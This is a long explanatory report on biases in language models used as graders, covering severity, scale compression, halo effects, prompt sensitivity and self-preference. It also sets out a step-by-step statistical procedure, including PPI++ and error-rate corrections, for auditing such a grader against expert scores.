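Scores also changed between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would shift only severity, which would make them hard to notice. Contrary to another prediction, adjusting for severity did not change which models agreed best with people by more than chance could explain.

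### Why subtracting a constant doesn't repair compression

The twelve graders gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too many on average and the strongest fifth 216 too few. Across all the essays, their scores averaged about 88 points too low. Adding 88 points to every score would correct the average but leave the weakest essays' scores 150 points too high and the strongest essays' scores 128 too low.

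From the formula for the line, the grader's error is a + (b − 1) × h. Subtracting a constant c changes only the first term, to a − c. The second term, which varies with the quality of the essay, remains unless b is 1. Correcting compression therefore requires stretching the scores as well as shifting them.

Sunkavalli calls the figures of 62 and 216 inflated upper bounds because, as with the conference papers, some essays were in the bottom fifth only because their marker was harsh. For a cleaner test, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first rater's score and then compared the models with the second rater, whose errors had no influence on the grouping. On two of the four tasks, all eleven models were harsher on better essays, so the compression there was real. A third task showed no compression. On the long narrative essays, the models were harsher on the weaker work.

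Shifting a model's scores can correct some of its pass/fail errors, but not all of them. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese exam, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human score. Shifting its scores, based on 100 essays with human scores, cut this to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of the essays. Stretching the scores as well gave the same 10% and 16%. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from disagreement about particular essays, which neither correction can remove.

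### The halo effect

A marker who likes an essay's prose may also give it high marks for argument and evidence. Exam researchers call this the halo effect, in which one good impression raises the scores on every criterion. A grader may likewise give a scientific summary high marks for accuracy because it is fluent.

Good writers are often good at several things, so high marks on every criterion don't prove a halo. Sunkavalli therefore used the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty to calculate an expected mark for each criterion, then subtracted it from the actual mark. If a grader should have given 3 for both structure and evidence but gave 4 for both, the differences are +1 and +1. The halo statistic is the average correlation between these differences across criteria.

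When Sunkavalli had the models grade the English essays on the trained raters' own criteria, the models looked better than the raters. The earlier, planned comparison had shown the opposite, with an average of 0.26 for the models on the Portuguese essays against 0.15 for the raters on two of the English tasks, but the essays and criteria were different.

| English task | Models (median) | The two human raters |
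|---|---|---|
| Task 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Task 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' halo figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the planned comparison. They changed only because the calculation used a different set of graders, since the humans' marks were the same. A statistic that changes this much can't show whether models or people have the stronger halo, and Sunkavalli leaves the question open. There is better evidence that grading each criterion in a separate prompt reduces the halo. When six of the cheaper models did this, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

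### How the prompt moves scores

How severely a model grades depends partly on its instructions. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the models' severity on the same essays changed by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, with some models becoming harsher and others milder. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the models' ranking by severity (a correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56).

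Li and colleagues varied smaller details of the prompt. For three of their five graders, the table shows how many of 2,780 scores changed compared with a prompt that described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and had no sample answer.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores described from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 29% | 46% |
| Scores described in random order | 23% | 26% | 35% |
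| Letters from E to A as labels | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| Roman numerals as labels | 17% | 29% | 33% |
| Sample answer with full marks | 46% | 38% | 36% |

Changing the order or the labels mostly moved individual scores up and down but left each grader's overall mix of high and low scores roughly the same, except for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. Sample answers affected the mix more. Three of the graders tended to repeat the score of a sample marked from 1 to 4, so the same grader could seem strict when shown a sample marked 2 and lenient when shown one marked 4.

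GPT-4o's scores agreed slightly better with human scores when the descriptions ran from 5 down to 1, so not every change made the grading worse. The percentages in the table also include any changes that would have happened if the researchers had rerun the original prompt.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues measured that random part separately. Seven graders scored each text with 5 as the best score, scored it again with the identical prompt, and then scored it with 1 as the best. The researchers converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, 6 minus the score) and calculated

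direction effect = (agreement between the two identical runs) − (agreement between the normal and reversed runs).

On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the results for three of the graders were as follows.

| Grader | Two identical runs | Normal and reversed runs | Direction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

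Gemma almost always repeats its own scores, so nearly all of the changes between its normal and reversed runs came from the reversal, while most of GPT-5.4's would have happened anyway. Comparing only the normal and reversed runs misses this difference and makes the two graders look equally robust. Across five datasets, the reversal's effect was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations of grader and dataset, and above two points in 30.

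For six of the seven graders, reversing the scale had the least effect on scores for consistency (whether a summary's claims follow from its source) and a larger effect on coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that reversal affects a criterion less when the grader can check it against something. Averaging the normal and reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, but never raised the rank correlation by more than 0.04.

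### Lenient on some tasks, strict on others

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) found that most graders were lenient. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions about their language and culture and marked 302 answers by three models. Five language models then graded the answers with the same rubrics, skipping any answer by a model from their own developer. The table gives the average error and the average size of the error regardless of direction, in percentage points.

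| Grader | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | +6.6 | 12.4 |

Four of the five graders scored too high on average, but their errors on individual answers were much larger than their average error. Of these four, Grok made the largest errors on individual answers but had the smallest average error, because its overly high and overly low scores nearly cancelled out.

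The rubric probably accounts for part of the leniency. It gave points for correct content and took points off for errors, but the experts listed only the errors they had found in that answer. Disagreeing with the expert about one of these penalties could only raise the score, so even random mistakes about penalties would look like generosity. GPT-5.4 was slightly strict overall because it withheld credit for content that the experts had accepted. Only one expert marked each answer, and the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, so the exact offsets would probably change with other experts.

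In one study, a model graded its own work more strictly than people did. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), Komarla had GPT-5-mini write 30 reports explaining statistics on racial disparities in Californian prison sentences. GPT-5-mini and people with university training in statistics then scored the reports from 0 to 1. The model's average was 0.71 and the people's was 0.76. The gap was widest on whether a report explained the limitations of its data, where the model gave 0.75 and people gave 0.94. The model was more generous only on the explanation of p-values, a measure of statistical significance (0.89 against 0.84).

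This doesn't rule out self-preference. GPT-5-mini graded no other model's reports, so it may be harsh on all reports and a little less harsh on its own. The result also shows that a model's leniency on one task is a poor guide to its leniency on another, because GPT-5-mini scored conference papers more than a point higher than their reviewers did.

The counts from these three studies are:

| Material | Graders more generous than people | Graders stricter than people |
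|---|---|---|
| Portuguese essays | 1 | 11 |
| English essays | 0 | 11 |
| Answers about Arabic language and culture | 4 | 1 |
| Statistical reports on sentencing | 0 | 1 |

The table shows that language models are not always generous. We can't add up its columns to find out whether graders in general are strict, because the same eleven models appear in both essay rows.

### Planting errors in good answers

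Offsets and slopes don't show what a grader overlooked. To find out, researchers can take a good summary, damage it in a known way and measure

fall = (score of the original) − (score of the damaged version).

A constant offset raises the scores of the original text and the version with the planted error equally, so it doesn't affect the drop between them. If a grader follows the line g = a + b × h, where g is its score and h is the human score, its drop is b times the human drop. Compression (b between 0 and 1) therefore shrinks the drop but doesn't remove it. If the score doesn't fall for an obvious error, the grader has either missed the error or given it no weight. Scores can change a little after any edit, so a harmless edit of the same length is a useful control.

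This method doesn't require anyone to decide what score the original deserves, because people only have to agree that the damaged version is worse. Two experiments from earlier sections used it. In one, graders scored sound research ideas above hollow or flawed versions only about half the time. In the other, graders hardly reacted when the links in a reference list led to the wrong papers.

*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) planted errors in answers to scientific questions. Four open models (two Llama 3.1 models, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large) answered 348 questions from 33 fields using five abstracts per question, and 73 biomedical questions using up to 40. The same models then graded all the answers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. For each criterion, the researchers damaged the answers in one subtle and one extreme way.

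| Criterion | Subtle damage | Extreme damage |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Add a sentence from a related answer | Add unrelated sports news |
| Completeness | Remove the last sentence | Remove the last sentence and add unrelated text |
| Cohesion | Swap the last two sentences | Shuffle all the sentences |
| Conciseness | Repeat the last sentence in other words | Add redundant text after every sentence |

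Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest grader, still gave answers containing sports news an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. This is a clear failure, because the prompt included the abstracts and none was about sport.

Scores for the subtle versions are harder to interpret. Swapping two sentences may barely harm an answer, and no person scored the damaged versions, so nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen. The planted errors also differ from the errors that matter most in science. A grader could learn to spot sports news in an answer and still accept a summary that says "cures" where the paper says "reduced symptoms".

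D'Souza and colleagues found no self-preference. All four graders gave Qwen's answers the highest average scores, even though the Llama and Mistral models could have favoured their own. This is good evidence against a strong preference, but a mild one could still exist. For example, Mistral's model could rank Qwen's answers first and still score its own higher than the other graders did. Qwen's ranking isn't evidence for or against self-preference, because either better answers or self-preference could explain it.

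AI reviewers can also give a paper a higher score when its science hasn't changed. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that their ratings could rise by about one point out of ten.

### What makes a grader generous

One common explanation for generous grading is that developers train models on answers that people approve of, which makes the models less likely to criticise. D'Souza and colleagues call the result "optimism bias". None of these studies tested this explanation, which would require grades from the same model before and after such training. The essay audit is evidence against it as a general account, because eleven of the twelve graders were harsher than people even though chat models are routinely trained on human preferences.

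Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested a simpler cause, which is that models favour certain numbers whatever they are grading. They asked five small open models for random numbers and recorded how far the answers were from an even spread. They then adjusted the model's preference for each number y by

B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y),

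where U(y) is the probability of y in an even spread and P(y) is the model's own. On a scale from 1 to 5, each number should come up 20% of the time. If a model says 4 in 40% of cases, the adjustment is log(0.2/0.4), or −0.69, which at full strength halves the weight of a 4 relative to an unbiased number. The researchers chose the strength using a sample of texts with human scores.

When the models graded the coherence of news summaries, the adjustment cut their average squared error from 2.15 to 1.02 and raised their rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38. It worked best when the request for a random number came after a description of the grading task. Without the description, the error fell only to 1.79, so the favoured numbers seem to depend on the task. Most of the gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, while Mistral's model hardly changed. The adjustment helped little when the models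 graded the helpfulness of chat answers.

A grader that favours the number 4 will seem generous when 5 is the best score and harsh when 1 is the best. This could explain some of the effect of reversing the scale, although Asato and colleagues did not reverse the scale and Kim and colleagues did not ask for random numbers.

YESciEval trained Llama 3.1 8B on the scores that the four models had given to undamaged answers, which made the model even more generous to damaged ones. Further training on damaged answers alone made it too harsh. Training it further on a mixture of damaged and undamaged answers gave the best result, with high scores for undamaged answers, about 3 for subtle damage and about 1 for extreme damage.

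The researchers had set those same scores as targets, and they tested the grader on the same kinds of damage used in training. The experiment therefore shows that a grader can become generous from training on examples that nearly all deserve high marks. It doesn't show that ordinary chat models became generous this way, or that the retrained grader would detect an exaggerated medical claim.

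## How to check a grader before relying on it

Suppose a team wants to grade 1,000 summaries of drug trials, with 250 from each of three language models and 250 written by people. The grader and model A come from the same developer, and models B and C come from two other developers. The team can check the grader in six steps, though no single step covers every bias.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
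|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample every source and quality level | Missing scores, cut-off texts | Any bias, until people score the sample |
| 2. Have two or more experts score the sample blind, and measure their agreement | How far people disagree | Mistakes that the experts share |
| 3. Compare the grader's offset by source and quality level | Leniency, scale compression, preference for machine-written text | Which faults the grader overlooks |
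| 4. Add graders from other developers | Self-preference, same-family preference | Preferences that all the graders share |
| 5. Plant errors | Faults that the grader overlooks | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| 6. Repeat when the grader changes | Shifts in severity or accuracy | Changes in the texts themselves |

### Choosing the prompt and rubric

An audit tests one grader with one prompt, so the team should choose the prompt before the audit. An elaborate prompt is rarely worth the effort. Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five ways of using a rubric in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), written for RAND, a US research organisation. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt. The other four have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, check the required items one at a time, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or use a program called DSPy to search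 for better wording.

The table shows GPT-4.1's average error against expert scores, as a percentage of the scale. A dash means the researchers did not try that combination.

| Method | Student essays | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks | Replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
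| One item at a time | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Searched-for wording | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The single prompt was the best or close to the best in every case. The small differences on essays and biology could be due to chance, since there were only 48 biology answers. Weaker models, however, did better when they checked one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

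Some of the large errors seem to come from failed prompts. On the DNA tasks, four of the five models had the same error, 18.8%, with the wording found by search, so they were probably all giving the same score every time. Dev and colleagues also report that the single prompt cut errors by 9 to 25 points compared with baseline graders, but those baselines were older or smaller models using the same kind of prompt, so the gain came from the choice of model. The study didn't compare errors by who wrote the answers, and one model wrote all the biology answers, so the results can't show whether any method reduces self-preference.

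How much detail a rubric needs depends on how many scores the grader gives at once. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on student essays. Replacing a bare scale with a full description of each score raised Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with people on a single overall score from 0.53 to 0.60, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. When the model scored six traits together, the full descriptions lowered agreement from 0.32 to 0.24.

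Models can also write rubrics, but experts still need to edit them. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi had five models write their own criteria for four kinds of text. The models produced five to eight criteria each time, many of which matched human ones. Siro et al. say the match was worst for biomedical summaries, but in their own results it averages about 68% for those and 55% for news summaries.

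The models were better at writing the criteria than at applying them to biomedical text. When they used human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations and replies to instructions, about 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. The models' scores matched their own earlier scores much better than they matched human scores. A grader that applies its own rubric consistently may therefore still misjudge a summary of a drug trial.

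### Drawing the sample

The team could pick 50 trials and take all four summaries of each, which gives 200 texts. A trial that is hard to summarise then affects every source equally. Without human-written summaries in the sample, the team couldn't tell whether the grader prefers machine-written text.

The sample also needs enough bad summaries. If 90% of the summaries are good, a random 50 will contain about five bad ones, too few to estimate how often the grader catches them. The team can add weak summaries, but it shouldn't pick them by the grader's scores or by the expert scores it will use later, because that would exaggerate the grader's errors, as with the conference papers. Instead, someone outside the expert group can sort the texts roughly into weak, middling and strong. When the team calculates an overall average, it must weight the weak texts down to their share of the full set.

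Before using any expert time, the team should look for missing scores, scores off the scale, and texts that stop mid-sentence. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) applied these checks to five graders of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Some answers from one of the two coaching models were cut off, which had contributed to its lower scores. One grader also flagged invented facts that no other grader found. The researchers meant these checks to narrow down the candidates before experts score anything, and they warn that graders can agree with one another and all be wrong. No dental expert has graded the answers yet.

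### Expert scores and expert agreement

The experts need the trial report, the grader's rubric and the summaries in random order, without authors' names or formatting that could reveal who wrote them. They shouldn't see the grader's scores. If the team wants them to guess who wrote each summary, it should ask after they have finished scoring, so that the guess can't affect the score.

The team should compare the experts with each other before comparing them with the grader. Suppose one expert's average score is 3.2, the other's is 3.8 and the grader's is 3.7. The grader is 0.5 points lenient by the first expert's standard and 0.1 points strict by the second's. It scores only 0.2 points above the experts' combined average, while the experts differ from each other by 0.6. If they disagree this much on the first 20 texts, they should discuss and revise the scale before scoring the rest.

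With at least three experts, the team can also test whether the grader represents the group as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend 50 to 100 texts for this. The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how close the grader's score and the missing expert's score are to those of the remaining experts. Suppose three experts give a summary 2, 3 and 3, and the grader gives it 3. Without the first expert, the remaining scores are both 3, so the grader is closer than the expert who gave 2. Without the second, the grader and the missing expert both gave 3, and the tie counts for both.

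Over all the texts, f is how often the grader is at least as close as a given expert, and h is how often the expert is at least as close as the grader. The grader beats that expert if the data clearly show that

f > h − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts. With f = 0.75 and h = 0.80, a grader would pass on a large enough sample despite being slightly worse than the expert. To replace the group, it must beat at least half of its members.

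On a set of news summaries, none of the six models passed overall when the prompt had no examples. Most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency with the source, and consistency matters most for a scientific summary. When the prompt included four scored examples, two of the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, beat more than half of the experts on average.

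A grader that hardly distinguishes good work from bad can still do well on the test. On the same summaries, a small Mistral model's scores correlated only 0.12 with people's, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o's. Yet the Mistral model was at least as close as an expert 62% of the time, while GPT-4o was only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven distribution of scores. If most summaries deserve about the same score, a grader that nearly always gives that score will usually be close. The test also pools all the sources, so a grader could pass while favouring model A.

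### Offsets by source and by quality level

For each text, the team subtracts the experts' average score from the grader's. If these differences have a standard deviation s, the 95% margin of error for the average of n texts is about

1.96 × s / √n.

With 50 texts and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√50, or about 0.28 points. An observed offset of +0.5 would then mean a true offset between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

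Suppose the team has 50 summaries from each source and gets these averages.

| Source | Experts | Grader | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (grader's developer) | 3.4 | 4.3 | +0.9 |
| Model B | 3.5 | 4.1 | +0.6 |
| Model C | 3.1 | 3.7 | +0.6 |
| People | 3.6 | 3.7 | +0.1 |

The grader barely overrates summaries written by people, but it overrates those by models B and C by half a point more. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.34 points, so a preference for machine-written text is fairly certain. The grader overrates model A's summaries by a further 0.3 points, which is within the same margin and could be chance. The team would need about 130 summaries from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points.

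The team should then compare the grader's offsets for weak, middling and strong summaries, because leniency towards weak work can look like a preference for one source, as it did with the conference papers. Splitting 50 texts in half widens the margin for each half to 0.39, so only large differences will be detectable.

Very few human scores are enough to detect a large offset. Kucia and colleagues calculated the smallest number of essays needed to detect each grader's offset, in steps of five starting at five. The median was between five and ten on all three datasets. Their graders were mostly too harsh, and on one dataset scored about a point too low on a five-point scale. But Llama 3.1 70B's offset of −0.05 on another dataset took as many as 1,460 essays to detect.

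A team should plan for more than these minimums. When the margin of error equals the true offset, about half of samples will fail to detect the offset. Doubling the number of texts raises the chance of detecting it to about 80%. Five texts may be enough to detect that a grader is harsh, but too few to tell whether it scores half a point or a point and a half too low.

Kucia and colleagues recommend using a small human-scored set to correct a grader's offset before relying on its scores. This corrects the average but not the individual scores. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B's offset for essay content was only +0.02, but its average error was 0.72 points on a five-point scale.

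### Adding graders from other developers

In the example, 50 summaries per source were too few to show whether the grader favours model A. A second grader can help because it can score all 1,000 summaries without more expert time. It should come from a developer whose models wrote none of the summaries.

Suppose the first grader gives models A and B average scores of 4.3 and 4.1, and the second gives them 3.9 and 4.0. The first grader's extra preference for model A is (4.3 − 4.1) − (3.9 − 4.0) = 0.3. With 250 summaries from each model, and a standard deviation of 1 in the difference between the two graders' scores, the margin of error is 0.18. The preference is larger than that, so the team can now be fairly sure it is real.

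Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extend this comparison to any number of graders and authors. In words, their equation is

tendency to score high = overall level + grader's leniency + author's quality + extra for this grader with this author.

The result is a position on a hidden scale, and the analysis estimates the cut-off points that turn positions into scores. For example, a position between the third and fourth cut-offs gives a score of 4. This avoids assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The last term in the equation measures self-preference or same-family preference. Researchers can add other terms, such as one for text length to see whether a grader rewards long answers.

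The equation estimates the author's quality from what the graders agree on, so it counts any preference they all share as quality. The team should therefore include the experts as graders too, and check whether their scores differ from the models' scores more on machine-written summaries than on human-written ones.

The same analysis can show why graders disagree. In one of the framework's examples, the graders agreed less than they would have by chance. Agreement rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues adjusted the scores for each grader's general leniency, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in leniency. All their examples use simulated scores, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how biased real graders are.

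Dubois and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance what size of difference is too small to matter. The team can call the grader fair only if the observed offset, plus or minus its margin of error, stays within that range. With 50 texts and a margin of 0.28, the team couldn't conclude that the true offset is below a quarter of a point, even if the observed offset were zero.

### Planting errors

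A grader can have an offset near zero and still miss serious mistakes. To test for this, the team can plant errors in good summaries from every source and count an error as caught if it lowers the score more than a harmless edit of similar length does.

With 40 damaged summaries, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Damaged summaries take little work to make, so the team could produce 100 from each source, which would narrow the margin to about 10 points and let the team check whether the grader misses more errors in model A's summaries than in the others. An expert should check a sample of the damaged versions to confirm that they are worse than the originals.

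A grader can have high overall accuracy and still miss most errors. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models grade feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. The graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 90% of summaries are good, a grader with those rates is right about 89% of the time, while one that accepts every summary is right 90% of the time.

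### Correcting a pass rate

If the team wants to know what share of the summaries is good enough to publish, it can correct the grader's pass rate for both kinds of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that medical researchers developed for imperfect screening tests:

true pass rate = (grader's pass rate + share of bad texts rejected − 1) / (share of good texts passed + share of bad texts rejected − 1).

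Suppose the grader passes 80% of all the summaries. On the expert-scored sample, it passed 95% of the good ones and rejected 60% of the bad ones. The corrected rate is

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55 = 73%.

If 73 of 100 summaries are good, the grader passes about 69 of the good ones and 11 of the 27 bad ones, for a total of about 80.

The same grader can look lenient on one set of texts and strict on another without changing its standard. With these error rates, the raw pass rate overstates the share of good texts when that share is below 89% and understates it when the share is higher. The raw pass rate also understates differences between sources. If 90% of one source's summaries are good and 40% of another's are, the grader passes 89.5% of the first and 62% of the second, so a gap of 50 points shrinks to 27.5.

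The correction divides by 0.55, which nearly doubles any error in the numbers above the line. An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small human-scored sample with predictions for a large unscored one. For a pass rate, the version called PPI++ is

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on everything − grader's pass rate on the sample).

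Suppose the experts pass 70% of a random sample, and the grader passes 78% of the same sample and 80% of all the summaries. By the grader's verdicts, the sample was slightly worse than the whole set, so the estimate should be a little above 70%. The method multiplies the 2-point difference by a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.68, so the estimate is 70 + 0.68 × 2 ≈ 71.4%. If the grader's verdicts are worthless, λ falls to zero and the estimate stays at the experts' 70%.

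The table shows approximate margins of error, in percentage points, if the grader has scored 1,000 summaries and 73% are good.

| Method | 50 expert verdicts | 200 expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts alone | 12 | 6 |
| Correction for error rates | 15 | 9 |
| PPI++ | 10 | 5 |

With this grader, the correction is less precise than ignoring the grader. If the grader correctly judged 95% of good summaries and 95% of bad ones, the correction's margin with 50 verdicts would fall to about 8 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

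Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 expert verdicts are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Their example is favourable because the grader passes 30% of texts, the same share it would pass if every text were bad, so the estimate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. In the team's case, the correction with 200 verdicts gives an interval about 17 points wide.

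One advantage of the correction is that it remains valid if the next batch contains more bad summaries, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. But the prediction-powered estimate needs a random sample from the batch the team is measuring. In its usual form, it also assumes that the team didn't choose later texts in response to earlier results.

### Separate corrections for each source

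The correction gives the wrong result if the grader's error rates differ between authors. Suppose 70% of the summaries from both model A and model B are good, and the grader passes 95% of the good ones from each. It rejects 60% of model B's bad summaries but only 40% of model A's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good summaries | 70% | 70% |
| Grader's pass rate | 84.5% | 78.5% |
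| Corrected with model B's error rates | 80.9% | 70% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 70% | 70% |

Using model B's error rates for both turns a false gap of six points into one of eleven.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data. Two graders judged responses to exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

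| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Grader's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model far ahead, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Separate error rates avoided that mistake, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ picked the right model but greatly overstated its lead. These problems arose because the grader could barely tell Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion in such cases instead of looking for a better formula.

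The other grader, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma's biology answers, although they came from its own family. So the team can't predict which way the error rates will differ. It also doesn't help much to test for a difference and use the same error rates for both models if the test finds none. In maths, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the graders judged the two models, but correcting with shared error rates still wrongly showed one model ahead.

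The safest plan is for experts to score a random sample from each source and for the team to estimate each source's pass rate separately. With 50 expert verdicts per source, PPI++ estimates have a margin of error of about 10 points for each pass rate and about 14 points for the difference between two sources.

The Singapore project used regression to estimate each grader's two error rates from feedback that people had already checked. With human verdicts on feedback from five models, its estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a grader's error rates will be similar on feedback from a new model. This worked for feedback on short programs, but the test covered only the six of 14 models whose feedback people had checked. Checking the five models' feedback took about 200 hours of human work.

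### Panels of graders

A panel of graders helps most when its members make different mistakes. If five graders overrate machine-written summaries by 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points, their average is 0.5 points too high, a smaller error than the worst grader's. A larger panel would average out more of the differences between graders, but it would not remove the half-point bias they share.

Voting can make a shared weakness worse. If each of 14 graders catches 25% of bad summaries and their mistakes are independent, a majority will catch only about 1%. Rejecting a summary when at least four graders object would catch about 48%. If each grader wrongly rejects 4% of good summaries, the four-grader rule would reject only 0.2% of them.

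The Singapore project found the same pattern with real graders. The largest error in its estimated rates was 17.6 points before voting, 14.8 with a majority vote, and 2.8 when four objections out of 14 were enough to reject feedback. The right number of objections depends on how lenient the panel is, so the team would need expert verdicts to choose that number.

Checking whether graders agree can't reveal a preference they all share. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026), Contreras had three graders from different developers rate 2,500 answers by 25 models, and 151 people rate 300 of those answers. The models also filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour. For responsiveness to users, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the graders' ratings but only 0.18 with the people's. The graders and the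 models may therefore share an idea of good behaviour that people don't.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a single test on 25 models, and Contreras could not rule out that all three sets of ratings reflect one common quality. The panel also did well in other respects, with an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings across five traits.

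The panel's ratings of wordiness correlated more strongly with the number of words than people's ratings did (0.87 compared with 0.44). Much of this apparent shared bias may come from noise in the human ratings, because correcting for their unreliability raises the human correlation to about 0.79.

A panel of models from several developers is still sensible if the team can afford it, because it reduces the effect of any one grader's preference for its own model family. The panel needs to be checked against the same expert-scored sample as a single grader.

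### Repeating the audit

The team should record the exact version of the grader and repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes. In the essay study, Claude Sonnet became much harsher from one version to the next.

The team can check a new grader without collecting new expert scores, by running it on the texts that the experts have already scored and comparing its scores with the old grader's, text by text. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.5, 50 texts are enough to estimate the average change to within 0.14 points. The team should keep these texts and scores private, since a later model might otherwise be trained on them and do better on the audit than on new summaries.

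A new summary-writing model needs new expert scores, because the grader's error rates for models A, B and C may not apply to it. The team should also treat a new version of model A as a new source.
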